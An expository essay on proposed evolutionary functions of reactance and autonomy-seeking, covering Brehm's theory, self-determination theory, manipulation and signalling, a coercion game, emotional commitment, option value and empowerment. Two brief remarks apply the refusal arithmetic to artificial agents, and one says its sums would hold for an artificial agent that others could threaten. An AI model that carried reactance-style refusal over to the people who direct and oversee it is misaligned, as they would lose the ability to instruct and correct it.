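# Evolutionary functions proposed for autonomy-seeking and reactance

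## What autonomy-seeking and reactance are, and what an evolutionary function is

People generally want to direct their own actions, and they push back when someone restricts them. Autonomy-seeking is a general label for that desire, whatever mechanism lies behind it, and psychologists call the pushback reactance. For example, a teenager gets up to wash the dishes, then sits down again when a parent calls from the next room and orders them to do it. The teenager had already decided to wash the dishes, but the job lost its appeal when it became someone else's decision.

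Behaviour like this looks wasteful. It spoils tempers, brings the teenager no visible benefit, and can make people refuse things they want or need. If it is part of human nature and not just a bad mood, it should have an explanation, either that it was useful to people's ancestors or that it was a by-product of something else that was. The answer also matters for artificial agents. They have no ancestors and get their drives from design and training, so whether a drive like this would be useful to them depends on what it is for.

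### Reactance in four steps

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. Researchers now usually divide it into four steps: a freedom, a threat to that freedom, the arousal of reactance, and an attempt to restore the freedom (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Tread on Me*).

To experience reactance, people must know that they have a freedom and feel capable of exercising it. Someone who has never thought of parking in a certain street feels no loss of freedom when the council bans parking there. The threat can be total, as with an outright ban, or partial, as with advice or a sales pitch. Even a favour can threaten a freedom if it creates pressure to reciprocate. Reactance is stronger when the threat is more severe or the intention to persuade is visible.

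Reactance itself is the third step, a motivation to get the freedom back. Since 2005 most researchers have measured it as a blend of anger and negative thoughts about the message or its source. People can try to restore the freedom directly by doing the forbidden thing, which researchers call the boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of American college students below the new legal age, who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. This is a field observation, and many things besides reactance affect how much students drink. A student who cannot get a drink may also watch friends drink instead, or criticize whoever made the rule. The forbidden thing often looks better than it did before, too.

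People who try to restore a freedom and fail may give up and feel helpless. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) cites evidence that reactance is stronger just before a restriction takes effect than afterwards, when resistance has become pointless.

Questionnaires suggest that people also differ in how easily they become reactant. In the most common one, the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, people rate their agreement with statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me" (quoted in *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media*). It is less clear whether the scale measures a stable trait. Rosenberg and colleagues report that some critics suspect such scales may measure little more than a person's general mood.

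*Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (Sensenig and Brehm, 1968) reports a classic experiment that resembles the case of the dishes. Sensenig and Brehm recruited 99 female students at Duke University and analysed the answers of 90. Each participant first rated her agreement with 15 opinion statements on a 31-point scale. She then learned that she would write short essays on five of the issues, and that another student in a separate room would choose which side both of them had to argue but might ask her preference first. The note from the other student was fake, and the experimenter always assigned the side the participant already favoured on whether federal aid to church-run schools should stop.

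The groups differed only in the wording of the note and in how many essays the students expected the other person to decide. A third of the students read a polite note that stated a preference and added "if it's all right with you". The rest read "I've decided we will both agree with this" (or "disagree"). Half of the students who read this blunter note expected the other person to decide only the first essay, and half expected her to decide all five. Before writing anything, every student rated her own true opinion again.

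Students who received the polite note moved 1.37 points further towards the side they already held. Those who faced a single order moved 0.27 points away from it, which was not reliably different from the polite group. Those who expected orders on all five essays moved 4.17 points away from their own opinion, reliably more than either of the other groups. So the students reacted to what the order implied for later choices as well as to the order itself. The effect varied considerably between students. In the most threatened group, 63 per cent moved away from their original view, compared with 30 per cent of the polite group, and scores in the threatened group varied much more widely.

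Sensenig and Brehm considered the obvious alternative explanations for the shift. The students did not find the bossy note-writer noticeably less likable or less competent. Displaced anger would explain why some students turned against money for church schools, but not why students who had opposed the money shifted in favour of it. The orders did not seem to lower the students' self-esteem either, since their confidence in their opinions rose slightly, if anything. The oddest part of the result is that the students gained nothing by shifting. They still had to write the essay, had no reason to think the note-writer would ever learn their opinion, and had probably made their own task harder.

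### The need for autonomy

Reactance arises only in response to a threat, whereas the need for autonomy in self-determination theory is present whether or not anyone is interfering. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed the theory. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000), they define a psychological need as an innate requirement for growth, integrity and well-being, and they list three: competence, relatedness and autonomy. They judge whether something is a need by what happens to people who go without it, including people who say they do not care about it.

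Deci and Ryan define autonomy as volition, the experience of acting from motives that one endorses. Their example is a man who sits down at the piano in the evening and loses himself in the music. Coercion would ruin the pleasure, even if he played the same notes. Their evidence comes partly from experiments with rewards. Paying people for an activity they already enjoy tends to make them do it less once the payment stops, and a meta-analysis of 128 studies found this effect for tangible rewards that depended on doing the task. Deci and Ryan admit that the finding is controversial, and an earlier meta-analysis had called it largely a myth.

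Under this definition, a person can obey and still be autonomous. A patient who follows a doctor's orders because she agrees with them is acting from her own motives. A rebel may not be. The teenager on the sofa, for example, wanted clean dishes and now has dirty ones. In *Rebels With a Cause?*, Van Petegem, Soenens and colleagues (2015) compare the two theories directly and note that self-determination theory does not count defiance as self-endorsed action, because the rule still determines what defiant people do, by making them do the opposite.

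Van Petegem and colleagues surveyed 544 Flemish high school students about their parents. A controlling style (guilt, threats, affection with conditions attached) was associated with a frustrated need for autonomy, with standardised coefficients of .54 for mothers and .52 for fathers. Frustration was in turn associated with proneness to reactance, at .59. Clear parental rules had almost no link with frustration, at .08 and .01. All the data came from the students' own reports at a single time, so the study cannot show whether controlling parents make teenagers reactant or reactant teenagers make parents controlling. But the results do suggest that pressure matters more to reactance than the existence of a rule, which would be hard to reconcile with an evolutionary account that predicts resentment of every restriction.

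Autonomy-seeking and reactance are easy to confuse with related desires, such as the desire to control outcomes, that is, to bring about the results one wants. People can direct their own actions without having much control over outcomes, as when a sailor freely chooses to cross in bad weather. They can also get the result they want without directing anything, as a passenger with an excellent driver does. Deci and Ryan complain that others equate autonomy with an internal locus of control, the belief that what happens to a person depends on their own actions. They regard an unusually strong desire for control as compensation for past frustration, like the unusual appetite of someone who has gone hungry.

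Power is control over what other people do. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* describes work in which M. Ena Inesi and colleagues contrasted power with choice, which they treated as control over one's own outcomes. People who lacked power wanted more choice, and people with plenty of choice strove less for power. If power and choice can substitute for each other, some apparent power-seeking may be motivated by a wish to be left alone.

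Independence means not relying on others. In *Autonomy in adolescence*, Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2024) trace a long debate among researchers on adolescence that stemmed from confusing independence with autonomy. They separate autonomy as independence from autonomy as volitional functioning, which means acting willingly. A daughter who asks her parents for advice because she wants it depends on them but is still autonomous. If parents throw their son out, he becomes independent but is hardly autonomous.

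The distinction between autonomy and independence matters for evolution because a taste for independence could be a local custom. *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003) reports a survey of 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States, in which autonomy was associated with well-being in every country. This is evidence against the need for autonomy being just an American value, though four modern countries are a small sample for a claim about the whole species.

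### Proximate mechanism and ultimate function

Biologists distinguish between proximate explanations, which describe how a behaviour works, and ultimate explanations, which describe why it exists. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) set out this distinction in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*. One of their examples, which *The Last Word On Ultimate Explanations?* retells, is a crying baby. The ultimate explanation is that crying signals the baby's needs. The baby knows nothing about signalling and cries because it is cold or hungry, which is the proximate explanation.

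Schumpe and Leander give a proximate explanation for reactance. They describe the mind as a network of goals and the means that serve them, in which an action that plainly harms one goal seems a more effective means to another. The worse ice cream is for a diet, for example, the more enjoyable it seems to the dieter. Breaking a rule can likewise seem an especially good way to be autonomous because it so obviously fails as a way to comply. Even if this is correct, it doesn't explain why human minds should have a need for autonomy near the top of the network, which is the ultimate question. The two kinds of explanation are compatible, but evidence for the mechanism is not by itself evidence for any particular function.

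An adaptation is a trait that natural selection favoured because of some effect it had, and that effect is its ultimate function. A by-product exists because it comes with something else that selection favoured. For example, blood is red because it contains haemoglobin, which selection favoured for carrying oxygen, not for its colour. Reactance could also be a by-product. Any creature with goals needs some way to respond to obstacles, and reactance may be that general response applied to a person giving orders.

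A trait's evolutionary function also depends on its past effects, because selection acted on ancestors in their own environments. Where present environments differ, there can be a mismatch, as when a taste for sugar that once led people to ripe fruit leads them to soft drinks. Similarly, a reader who resents a printed health warning may be using a response that suited face-to-face dealings with known people. Whether a trait is harmful or beneficial today is therefore only weak evidence about whether it has a function. But mismatch can be used to defend nearly any theory against nearly any contrary finding, so it is a credible explanation only when someone can say which feature of the environment changed and how that makes the mechanism misfire.

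### What a functional claim must show

For reactance to have an evolutionary function, it must have helped with a problem that ancestors faced repeatedly over many generations. It must also have done more good than harm, measured in surviving offspring, and reactance can cause quarrels, drive away allies and lead people to reject good advice. Whether the good outweighs the harm depends partly on how often instructions are harmful, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each refusal does one unit of harm, and one instruction in twenty would do fifty units of harm if obeyed. Refusing all twenty does twenty units of harm and prevents fifty. If only one instruction in a hundred is that harmful, refusing all hundred does a hundred units of harm and prevents fifty. Nobody can observe the true rates among ancestral humans, so arguments of this kind show that a function is possible and seldom much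 more.

Evidence for a function must therefore come mostly from design, meaning features that the proposed function predicts and its rivals do not. If reactance exists to deal with other people, a hostile neighbour who blocks a road should provoke much more of it than a fallen tree that blocks the same road. If it exists to protect options, losing the road should matter in both cases. The Duke experiment also provides some evidence against the idea that reactance exists only to show others that one will not take orders, because the change of opinion was private and the note-writer would never discover it. That idea could still be right if the private shift prepares a person for public defiance later.

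Such tests need to distinguish reactance from other kinds of resistance. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* separates three motives for resisting a persuasive message: a threat to freedom, reluctance to change, and concern about deception. Someone who refuses to listen to a salesman may have any of them, and the refusal alone is not enough to tell which.

Reactance researchers have rarely studied the evolutionary function of reactance. Schumpe and Leander say that researchers have mostly tried to predict when reactance occurs, how it feels and what people then do, while theory about the motivational process behind it remains incomplete and "largely speculative". Their criticism concerns proximate explanations, which have received most of the effort. Rosenberg and Siegel (2018), in *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory*, sort the research into five waves (the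 original theory and its tests, clinical psychology, communication, measurement, and a return to motivation), none of which concerns evolution. Brehm briefly mentioned the survival value of choice, and Deci and Ryan argue that psychological needs brought an adaptive advantage, but reactance researchers have not developed either suggestion into a programme of tests.

There are four main proposals about function. The first is that the drive defends people against exploitation and against manipulation, meaning influence that changes a person's behaviour in a way that benefits the influencer and harms that person. The second is that it keeps options open so that people can choose later, when they know more. The third, from anthropology, is that it helped members of egalitarian foraging bands resist anyone who tried to dominate them. The fourth is that people who choose for themselves learn faster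 what their own actions can do. All four could be partly true, since one trait can serve several functions. They could also all be wrong if autonomy-seeking is just general self-regulation or a by-product of having goals.

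## Defence against exploitation and manipulation

The case for reactance as a defence rests on two premises, that people's interests differ and that trying to influence someone takes little effort. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, observe that other people's interests often overlap with our own but rarely match them exactly, so in many situations they gain by misleading us. A man who wants help with his roof can ask, flatter, nag or threaten his neighbour, all of which take less effort than carrying the tiles himself. Someone who gave in every time would have spent much of their life working for other people, and would probably have left fewer children than someone who resisted. If the tendency to resist was partly heritable, selection would have favoured it.

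Resisting influence has drawbacks, and listening to others is usually beneficial. Sperber and colleagues argue that communication could hardly be so common unless people calibrated their trust well enough to benefit from it on average. The need to guard against manipulation therefore supports a selective defence that blocks harmful influence and lets the rest through. Reactance does not always look selective. For example, a teenager who resists being told to do the dishes is resisting something harmless.

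### Signals as manipulation

Biologists have studied a similar problem in other animals. In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that a signal evolves because it gets the receiver to do something that benefits the signaller, whether or not the receiver gains. They were challenging a view once held by many biologists, that animals signal to share information for everyone's benefit. According to Hurd's encyclopedia article on honest signals, Dawkins and Krebs concluded that where interests conflict, signallers evolve exaggerated displays that lead receivers to act against their own interests, and receivers evolve more and more "sales resistance". This is an arms race, in which each improvement on one side selects for an improvement on the other.

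Dan Sperber, in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation* (2001), calls this original view too extreme. He says the same of the opposite view, held by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, that people naturally speak the truth and believe what they hear. Krebs and Dawkins themselves gave the receiver a larger part in a second paper, *Animal signals* (1984). Receivers gain by predicting what others will do. A dog that sees another bare its teeth can retreat before the bite. But once dogs retreat from bared teeth, a dog can bare its teeth with no intention of biting. Krebs and Dawkins wrote that this kind of mind-reading gives a manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system".

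Krebs and Dawkins's 1984 paper also predicted when resistance should be strong. Where interests conflict, signals should take more effort to produce and receivers should become sceptical. Where interests agree, signals should become quiet and take little effort, which the paper called "conspiratorial whispers". Noble built a general model covering both cases in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*. For example, a friend can murmur "mind the step" and meet no resistance, while a salesman needs charm and persistence. This fits the finding that reactance is stronger when the intention to persuade is visible, since visible effort suggests that the speaker expects opposition.

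An arms race does not guarantee that the victims will evolve a good defence. *Arms Races and Manipulation, Part II* (2006), a blog post on Dawkins's work, retells his example of the garden warbler that keeps feeding a cuckoo chick several times its own size, even though some host birds can spot a cuckoo's egg. Dawkins argues that the two sides face unequal pressure. Every cuckoo descends from an unbroken line of cuckoos that fooled their hosts, whereas most of a warbler's ancestors never met a cuckoo. Humans are better placed than warblers to evolve a defence because people manipulate members of their own species, so everyone's ancestors met manipulators often and were sometimes manipulators themselves.

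Even so, defences may never catch up with manipulation. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) reviewed game-theory models of such conflicts and found that the stable outcomes often depend on allowing only a few strategies and assuming that the players know everything about their environment. Under more realistic assumptions, the equilibrium disappears and exploitative strategies dominate. This makes the defence account hard to test, because both successful resistance and successful manipulation are compatible with it.

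### Parents and children

Teenagers mostly resist their parents, who are among the people least likely to want to harm them. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1974 that some conflict should exist even between parents and children, because natural selection acts on inclusive fitness. This counts an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. A parent is equally related to all its children, but a child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling.

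Suppose a parent teaches a child to give up food, so that the child loses 3 units of fitness and a full sibling gains 4. The parent values both children equally, so for the parent this is a net gain of 1. The child values the sibling's fitness half as much as its own, so it counts the sibling's gain as 2 and has a net loss of 1. Selection should favour parents who teach this lesson and children who resist it.

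Parent and child disagree only when the sibling gains between 3 and 6. Above 6, the act is worth it for the child too, and below 3, the parent has no reason to ask. For a half-sibling, whom the child weights at a quarter, the range is 3 to 12. Children should therefore accept most of what their parents teach, such as which berries are poisonous, and resist mainly when taught to give way to someone else. This partly contradicts Sperber and colleagues, who list teaching one's own children among the situations in which a speaker gains nothing by misleading. On Trivers's account, a parent sometimes does gain, for example by exaggerating how much a brother needs the food.

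It is less clear how much behaviour this explains. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, reported widespread dissatisfaction with how few testable predictions the theory had produced, though he saw more promise in newer models that predict how the conflict is settled. Maestripieri (2002), in *Parent–Offspring Conflict in Primates*, describes an objection from primate researchers that mothers and offspring would both do better to agree on the allocation of care than to fight over it. The objection has some force, since fighting uses up resources that either side could have had, but both sides can prefer agreement to fighting and still want different allocations.

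Trivers's theory also concerns what parents ask for, while the Flemish survey by Van Petegem and colleagues suggests that reactance depends more on how they ask. The two can be reconciled if pressure is a sign of conflicting interests, since a parent who has to threaten is more likely to be asking for something that the child would not choose in its own interest. This sign is not very reliable, because parents also shout at children who run into the road. Nor does it explain why the teenager refused to do the dishes after deciding that the job was worth doing. If refusing made sense in that case, the reason must be what obeying would have led to later.

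### A coercion game

A simple game shows how refusing one order can affect the next. A demander decides whether to order a target to hand something over, and the target obeys or refuses. Assume for now that the demander always punishes refusal.

| Outcome | Demander | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No demand | 0 | 0 |
| Target obeys | +3 | −3 |
| Target refuses and demander punishes | −1 | −5 |

Suppose that nobody can tell in advance who will refuse, and that each pair meets only once. If a demander tries 100 targets and 70 refuse, he gains 90 from the 30 who comply and loses 70 on punishment, for a net gain of 20. If 80 refuse, he gains 60 and loses 80, for a net loss of 20. Making demands results in a net loss once more than three quarters of targets refuse.

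A population of refusers would therefore be safe, but selection would not produce one. When refusers are rare, demands are profitable and common, and each refuser loses 5 where an obedient target loses 3. Refusers protect everyone, including those who would have obeyed, by making demands less profitable, but only refusers bear the extra loss. Even if they somehow exceeded three quarters of the population, their share would not stay that high. Without demands, refusers and obeyers would do equally well, but an occasional misguided demand would harm refusers more, so their share would fall until demands became profitable again.

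When demanders can see who will refuse, they leave those people alone and pick on the obedient. A refuser then loses nothing while an obeyer loses 3, so refusal is the better strategy even for the only refuser in the population.

The sign of defiance has to be very reliable, though. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 are refusers and observers can judge anyone's disposition correctly nine times in ten. They will identify 45 of the refusers and mistake 95 obedient people for refusers. A demander who tries all 140 gains 285 from the obedient ones and loses only 45 by punishing the others, so ignoring the sign is worthwhile. With refusers this rare, observers would have to be right more than 98 per cent of the time before defiant looks deterred demands. People also have an incentive to bluff, because someone who looked defiant but obeyed when pressed would escape most demands and never be punished.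 If enough people did this, looking defiant would no longer predict refusal.

Repeated demands favour refusal more dependably. If the demander gives up on a target after one refusal, a refuser loses 5 once, while an obeyer loses 3 every time. By the second demand, the refuser has lost 5 and the obeyer 6. If the demander gives up only after three refusals, the refuser loses 15, and refusing is better only if an obedient target would have faced at least six demands. People in small groups deal with the same individuals for years and hear about what happened to others, so they have many chances to learn who is not worth ordering about. These sums do not depend on the target being human, so they would apply equally to an artificial agent that others could threaten.

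Repetition also gives demanders a reason to test strangers. If a compliant stranger would yield ten times, a first attempt could gain 30 and risks 1, so it is worth making unless about 97 per cent of people refuse. If this account is right, people should keep trying, and their targets should care most about what a first order implies for the future. This fits the finding that the Duke students reacted much more strongly when they expected five orders than when they expected one, although their ratings were private and so could not have deterred the note-writer.

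### Emotions as commitments

Once the demander in this game has made the threat, the target loses 3 by obeying and 5 by refusing, so a calculating target would obey. A reputation for refusing is useful only if the person really does refuse when it hurts. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed such problems as strategic commitment, in which people improve their bargaining position by limiting their own freedom. A general who burns the bridges behind an army, for example, convinces the enemy that the army will not retreat. If reactance works in the same way, a motive to protect one's freedom would operate by taking a choice away.

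Several economists have suggested that emotions can commit people to actions they will later want to avoid. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, modelled tastes that have this effect. His example is blushing, which is embarrassing when it reveals a lie but valuable to someone who wants others to trust them. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises Frank's later book, in which anger makes people punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so. Such anger would not deter anyone if people could switch it off whenever acting on it left them worse off. Jack Hirshleifer made a case similar to Frank's in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, used the idea to explain why people have emotions they cannot control.

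In the coercion game, reactance makes obeying feel worse than the material loss of 3. If giving in to an order feels as bad as losing another 3, obeying feels like a loss of 6, while refusing is still a loss of 5. The target therefore refuses without considering reputation, but still gains a reputation for refusing.

*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) reviews experiments on whether other people respond to such emotions. In one, participants played an online ultimatum game for a dollar, in which a proposer offers a split and a responder either accepts it or destroys the whole pot. Before making an offer, the proposer received a written demand and a short video of the supposed responder, an actress with either an angry or a neutral face. When she demanded 70 per cent, proposers offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded half, her expression made no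 difference, presumably because people already expect others to reject less than half. So anger made a doubtful threat more believable and did not simply frighten people into generosity. However, the stakes were tiny, and the actress was trying to extract money, not refusing to hand it over.

A second experiment in the same review gives less support to the idea of visible dispositions. Players who smiled more before a prisoner's dilemma were more likely to cooperate, but the partners who saw the smiles were not reliably more likely to do so. Reed and DeScioli suggest that the partners may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to take advantage. Other experiments have found that smiles do make partners more likely to cooperate.

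Commitment also works for bullies, which weakens the argument. Punishing a target who has already refused leaves the demander worse off by 1, so a calculating demander would not punish, and a target who knew that could refuse safely. The demander needs anger to make the threat believable. The theory therefore predicts rage at being disobeyed as readily as reactance, and when both parties are committed, both lose. Which emotion selection favours more will depend on details such as who can hold out longest.

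Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, question the game theory behind Frank's position. They argue that it depends on constrained maximization, David Gauthier's idea that a rational agent can adopt a policy of keeping agreements and stick to it even when breaking one would benefit the agent more. They regard the criticism of that idea as devastating. One common objection is that an agent who is still free to choose will break the agreement, while one who is not free never really faced the original choice. This objection weakens a theory of rational choice more than an evolutionary one, because selection can favour a whole disposition without anyone having to choose it. But it still means that either the payoffs in the game need to include the feelings, or the feelings need an explanation that does not assume the person could have acted otherwise.

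### Epistemic vigilance

If reactance evolved to defend against manipulation, it has to add something to epistemic vigilance, another human defence. Sperber and colleagues use this term for a set of mental mechanisms that reduce the risk of accepting false information from others. They compare it with walking along a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but still casually monitor everyone's path, and watch more closely when somebody behaves oddly.

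Vigilance applies to both the source of a message and its content. A good source has to be competent and well-meaning, and both qualities can vary with the topic. For example, one may trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. People also compare what they hear with what they already believe. These abilities appear early. At 16 months, children notice when a familiar word is misused, and by age two they often correct false statements. Three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will say something false.

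Some psychologists think people are more gullible than this. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about invented meanings of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people believe first and check afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what the words meant. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer believed them automatically.

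Reactance differs from vigilance. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment in which people's judgments of equally strong arguments did not seem to depend on whether they greatly trusted or greatly distrusted the source. They note that a scoundrel's mathematical proof is as convincing to a competent audience as an honest person's. The Duke students, by contrast, turned against opinions they already held, without thinking noticeably worse of the note-writer. Vigilance towards either the source or the content would not explain that change.

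Vigilance and reactance could still have different functions. Vigilance protects against false beliefs, but someone who believes everything a robber says must still decide whether to hand over the money. Sperber and colleagues note that a speaker who makes a request claims enough practical or moral authority to expect compliance, much as a speaker who makes an assertion claims to know something. Reactance could be how people check claims to authority over their actions. It might also serve as a crude backup where vigilance works poorly, since people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even a three-year-old's, but can usually tell when someone is pressuring them.

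How much people need reactance as a backup defence depends on how well vigilance works, which is disputed. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Hugo Mercier for its podcast, summarises his view that people are, if anything, too hard to influence, and that mass persuasion by politicians and advertisers almost never changes public opinion much. A *Book Review* on the site Traditions of Conflict agrees that people resist new ideas by default but thinks Mercier underestimates how well self-interested deception works. The philosophical paper *Belief* also stresses human gullibility, and objects to theories that reduce belief to vigilance. Neither view gives the defence account of reactance much support. Reactance has less to do if vigilance works well, and if manipulation often succeeds, people had more need of a second defence but reactance is evidently not a very good one.

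### Good advice and false alarms

A defence against harmful influence should let good advice through, but reactance often blocks it. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) found in a web experiment with 955 people that the standard sequence from threat to reactance to response fitted reactions to advice better than the alternatives it compared. Advice carries no penalty for refusal and often comes from people who mean well. Herbert Simon's notion of docility, a readiness to learn from others without checking each instruction, implies that rejecting advice can leave a person worse off.

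The usual reply is that false alarms may do less harm than misses. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is annoying, but one that fails to sound during a fire is worse. Sperber and colleagues make a related point about trust, that there is no failsafe way to reject all misinformation without also rejecting some accurate information. Selection can shift the balance between the two kinds of error but cannot eliminate both.

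In the earlier example, refusing every instruction did more harm than it prevented, because each refusal did 1 unit of harm and only one instruction in a hundred would have done 50. Suppose instead that people refuse only when they feel pressure, and that pressure accompanies eight in ten harmful instructions and one in ten harmless ones. Out of 1,000 instructions, they refuse 8 of the 10 harmful ones and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. These 107 refusals do 107 units of harm and prevent 400, so the habit is well worth having even though more than nine in ten refusals are mistakes.

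People often reject good advice, but that alone does not refute the defence account. This reply works only if pressure predicted harm better than chance among human ancestors, which the invented figures above do not show. It also makes the account too easy to defend unless the account makes predictions that could turn out false. If false alarms persist because they do little harm, reactance should fall when refusing is obviously dangerous, as with a shouted warning about a snake, or when the person giving the order plainly has nothing to gain. Experiments that vary persuasive intent and control can test some of these predictions. If people resisted just as strongly when nobody could benefit from their obedience, that would count against the defence account and in favour of a more general dislike of losing options.

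### Reverse psychology

Reactance can be a false alarm, but a manipulator can also trigger it deliberately. Someone who always does the opposite of what they are told is as easy to control as someone who always obeys. A father who wants his daughter to read a book can tell her that she is too young for it. Trinity College Dublin's *The 'Braveheart effect'* describes how companies exploit the desire for freedom. A seller might present an ordinary pair of jeans as an act of rebellion.

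Reverse psychology is a more serious problem for the defence account than the rejection of good advice, because it involves the kind of harm that the defence should prevent. It also conflicts with the argument that a visible disposition to refuse protects its holder. In the coercion game, refusers did well because others knew they would refuse. A manipulator can use the same knowledge to choose an order that will provoke the desired refusal, which is the kind of exploitation that Krebs and Dawkins warned about.

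Forbidding something in order to encourage it works best when there are only two options, since telling someone not to marry Tom does not determine whether they marry Dick or stay single. It also works only on defiant people, so a manipulator who cannot tell them from obedient people gets more compliance with a plain order, unless the defiant are in the majority. Finally, the target must not recognise the manipulation. The Trinity College Dublin article suggests that people who become aware of "dark nudges", which companies use to make customers act against their own interests, may react against those too.

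Selection for defence should still favour plain refusal over doing the opposite. Someone who resists pressure and does what they would have done anyway can deter bullies without becoming easy to steer. Reactance includes this kind of refusal, but it also includes the boomerang effect, in which people move towards the opposite of what they are told. At Duke, a note-writer could have weakened the students' convictions by ordering them to hold the views they already held.

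## Keeping future options open

People might mind losing an option even when nobody gains from the loss, because they rarely know in advance what they will need. If reactance only defended them against exploitation, such a loss should not bother them much. According to *Don't Tread on Me*, Brehm suggested in 1966 that freedom of choice may have evolutionary roots, probably because people do better when they can weigh several actions and choose one that suits the situation.

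Brehm also predicted that losing a freedom would arouse more reactance when nothing else meets the same need. Taking a dish away from a hungry person, for example, should provoke more reactance if the cupboard is empty than if it is full. Researchers have hardly tested this prediction, but it makes sense if the function of reactance is to keep useful options available.

### The value of choosing later

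Option value is the expected gain from being able to choose later, after learning more, instead of committing now. Suppose a forager knows of two berry patches, each with an independent 50% chance of being worth 10 and otherwise worth 0. If the forager commits to one patch today, the expected value is 5. If the forager waits until the berries ripen, the payoff is 10 unless both patches fail, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected value is 7.5. The option value is the difference, 2.5.

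A third patch raises the average to 8.75, because all three fail only one time in eight. Each further patch adds half as much as the one before. Losing one of two patches therefore does four times as much harm as losing one of four, which illustrates Brehm's point about the empty cupboard.

The gain depends on learning something before the choice. If no news about the berries will arrive in time, the forager can expect 5 no matter how many patches are open. If there is a 40 per cent chance of news, the second patch is worth 1. It is worth nothing if the same frost would ruin both patches, or if every patch is certain to yield exactly 5. So people who valued freedom only for this reason would care about it most when the future was uncertain and they expected to learn more soon.

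Economists have a general version of this argument. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between sets of options from which a person will later pick one item. A person with a preference for flexibility regards any set as at least as good as every smaller set inside it. Kreps proved that choices of this kind can make sense as the choices of someone "uncertain about future tastes". Sadowski, an economist at Duke University, gives the formula in a paper that builds on this result:

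$$V(A) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,\max_{x \in A} u_s(x)$$

Here A is the set of options, s is one way the person's tastes may turn out, p(s) is its probability, and u is how much the person would then like each item x. The formula averages the value of the best item in the set over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It also applies to the berries, although the forager is uncertain about the patches rather than their own tastes. The best available patch is worth 10 in three of the four equally likely outcomes and 0 in the fourth, so the average is again 7.5.

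The theorem describes people's choices but not their reasons for them. Someone who simply likes having as many options as possible also fits the formula, because they choose as if they will want exactly one item and have no idea which. The same choices can therefore come from liking options for their own sake or from responding sensibly to uncertainty.

More options are not always better. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's model to people who sometimes prefer to limit their own options. Someone who keeps no biscuits in the house, for example, is removing an option on purpose. A drive that always favoured more options would work against that choice.

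### Measuring options in bits

Option value depends on knowing what each option might be worth. Empowerment is a measure that does without this knowledge. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what the agent later observes. Channel capacity comes from communication theory, where it means the most information that a sender can reliably get through to a receiver. In this case the agent is both, sending by acting and receiving by looking at what happened:

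$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

I(A;S), the mutual information between the action A and the later observation S, measures how much the observation reveals about which action the agent took. The maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when every action has one certain result, this maximum equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

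The main example is an agent on a grid that can move north, east, south or west, or stay put. In an open cell, the five actions lead to five different places, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corridor with walls on two sides, it can reach only three places, including the one it is in, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. In a sealed cell, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is 0.

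The results also have to depend on what the agent does. If wind carried it to one of five cells at random, whatever it tried to do, it could end up in five places but would have no empowerment. The agent must also be able to perceive the difference. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that can push a box. Standing near the box increases the agent's empowerment only if it can see where the box goes.

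An agent's empowerment also depends on how far ahead it looks. In the middle of a locked room three cells wide and three long, an agent that looks only one move ahead has 2.32 bits of empowerment, the same as in an open field, so it would not detect that it is confined. Over two moves, it can reach 13 cells in the field but only 9 in the room, so its empowerment is 3.70 bits in the field and 3.17 in the room.

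Salge and colleagues think empowerment may be related to evolution. An animal that touches fire pulls away because it feels pain, not because it works out how burns affect its chances of reproducing. Pain is a good enough stand-in for danger. Empowerment could likewise be a stand-in for being prepared, and they hypothesise that animals without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising it. They say the work so far is not conclusive.

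Empowerment and option value can differ. Three doors into three identical rooms give an agent 1.58 bits of empowerment, as long as it can tell the rooms apart, but no option value. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a version of empowerment that counts only influence over selected features of the future, which narrows the gap but requires someone to select the features. If people make an effort to keep identical rooms available, they are behaving more like empowerment maximisers than like foragers who calculate option value.

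### Disappearing doors

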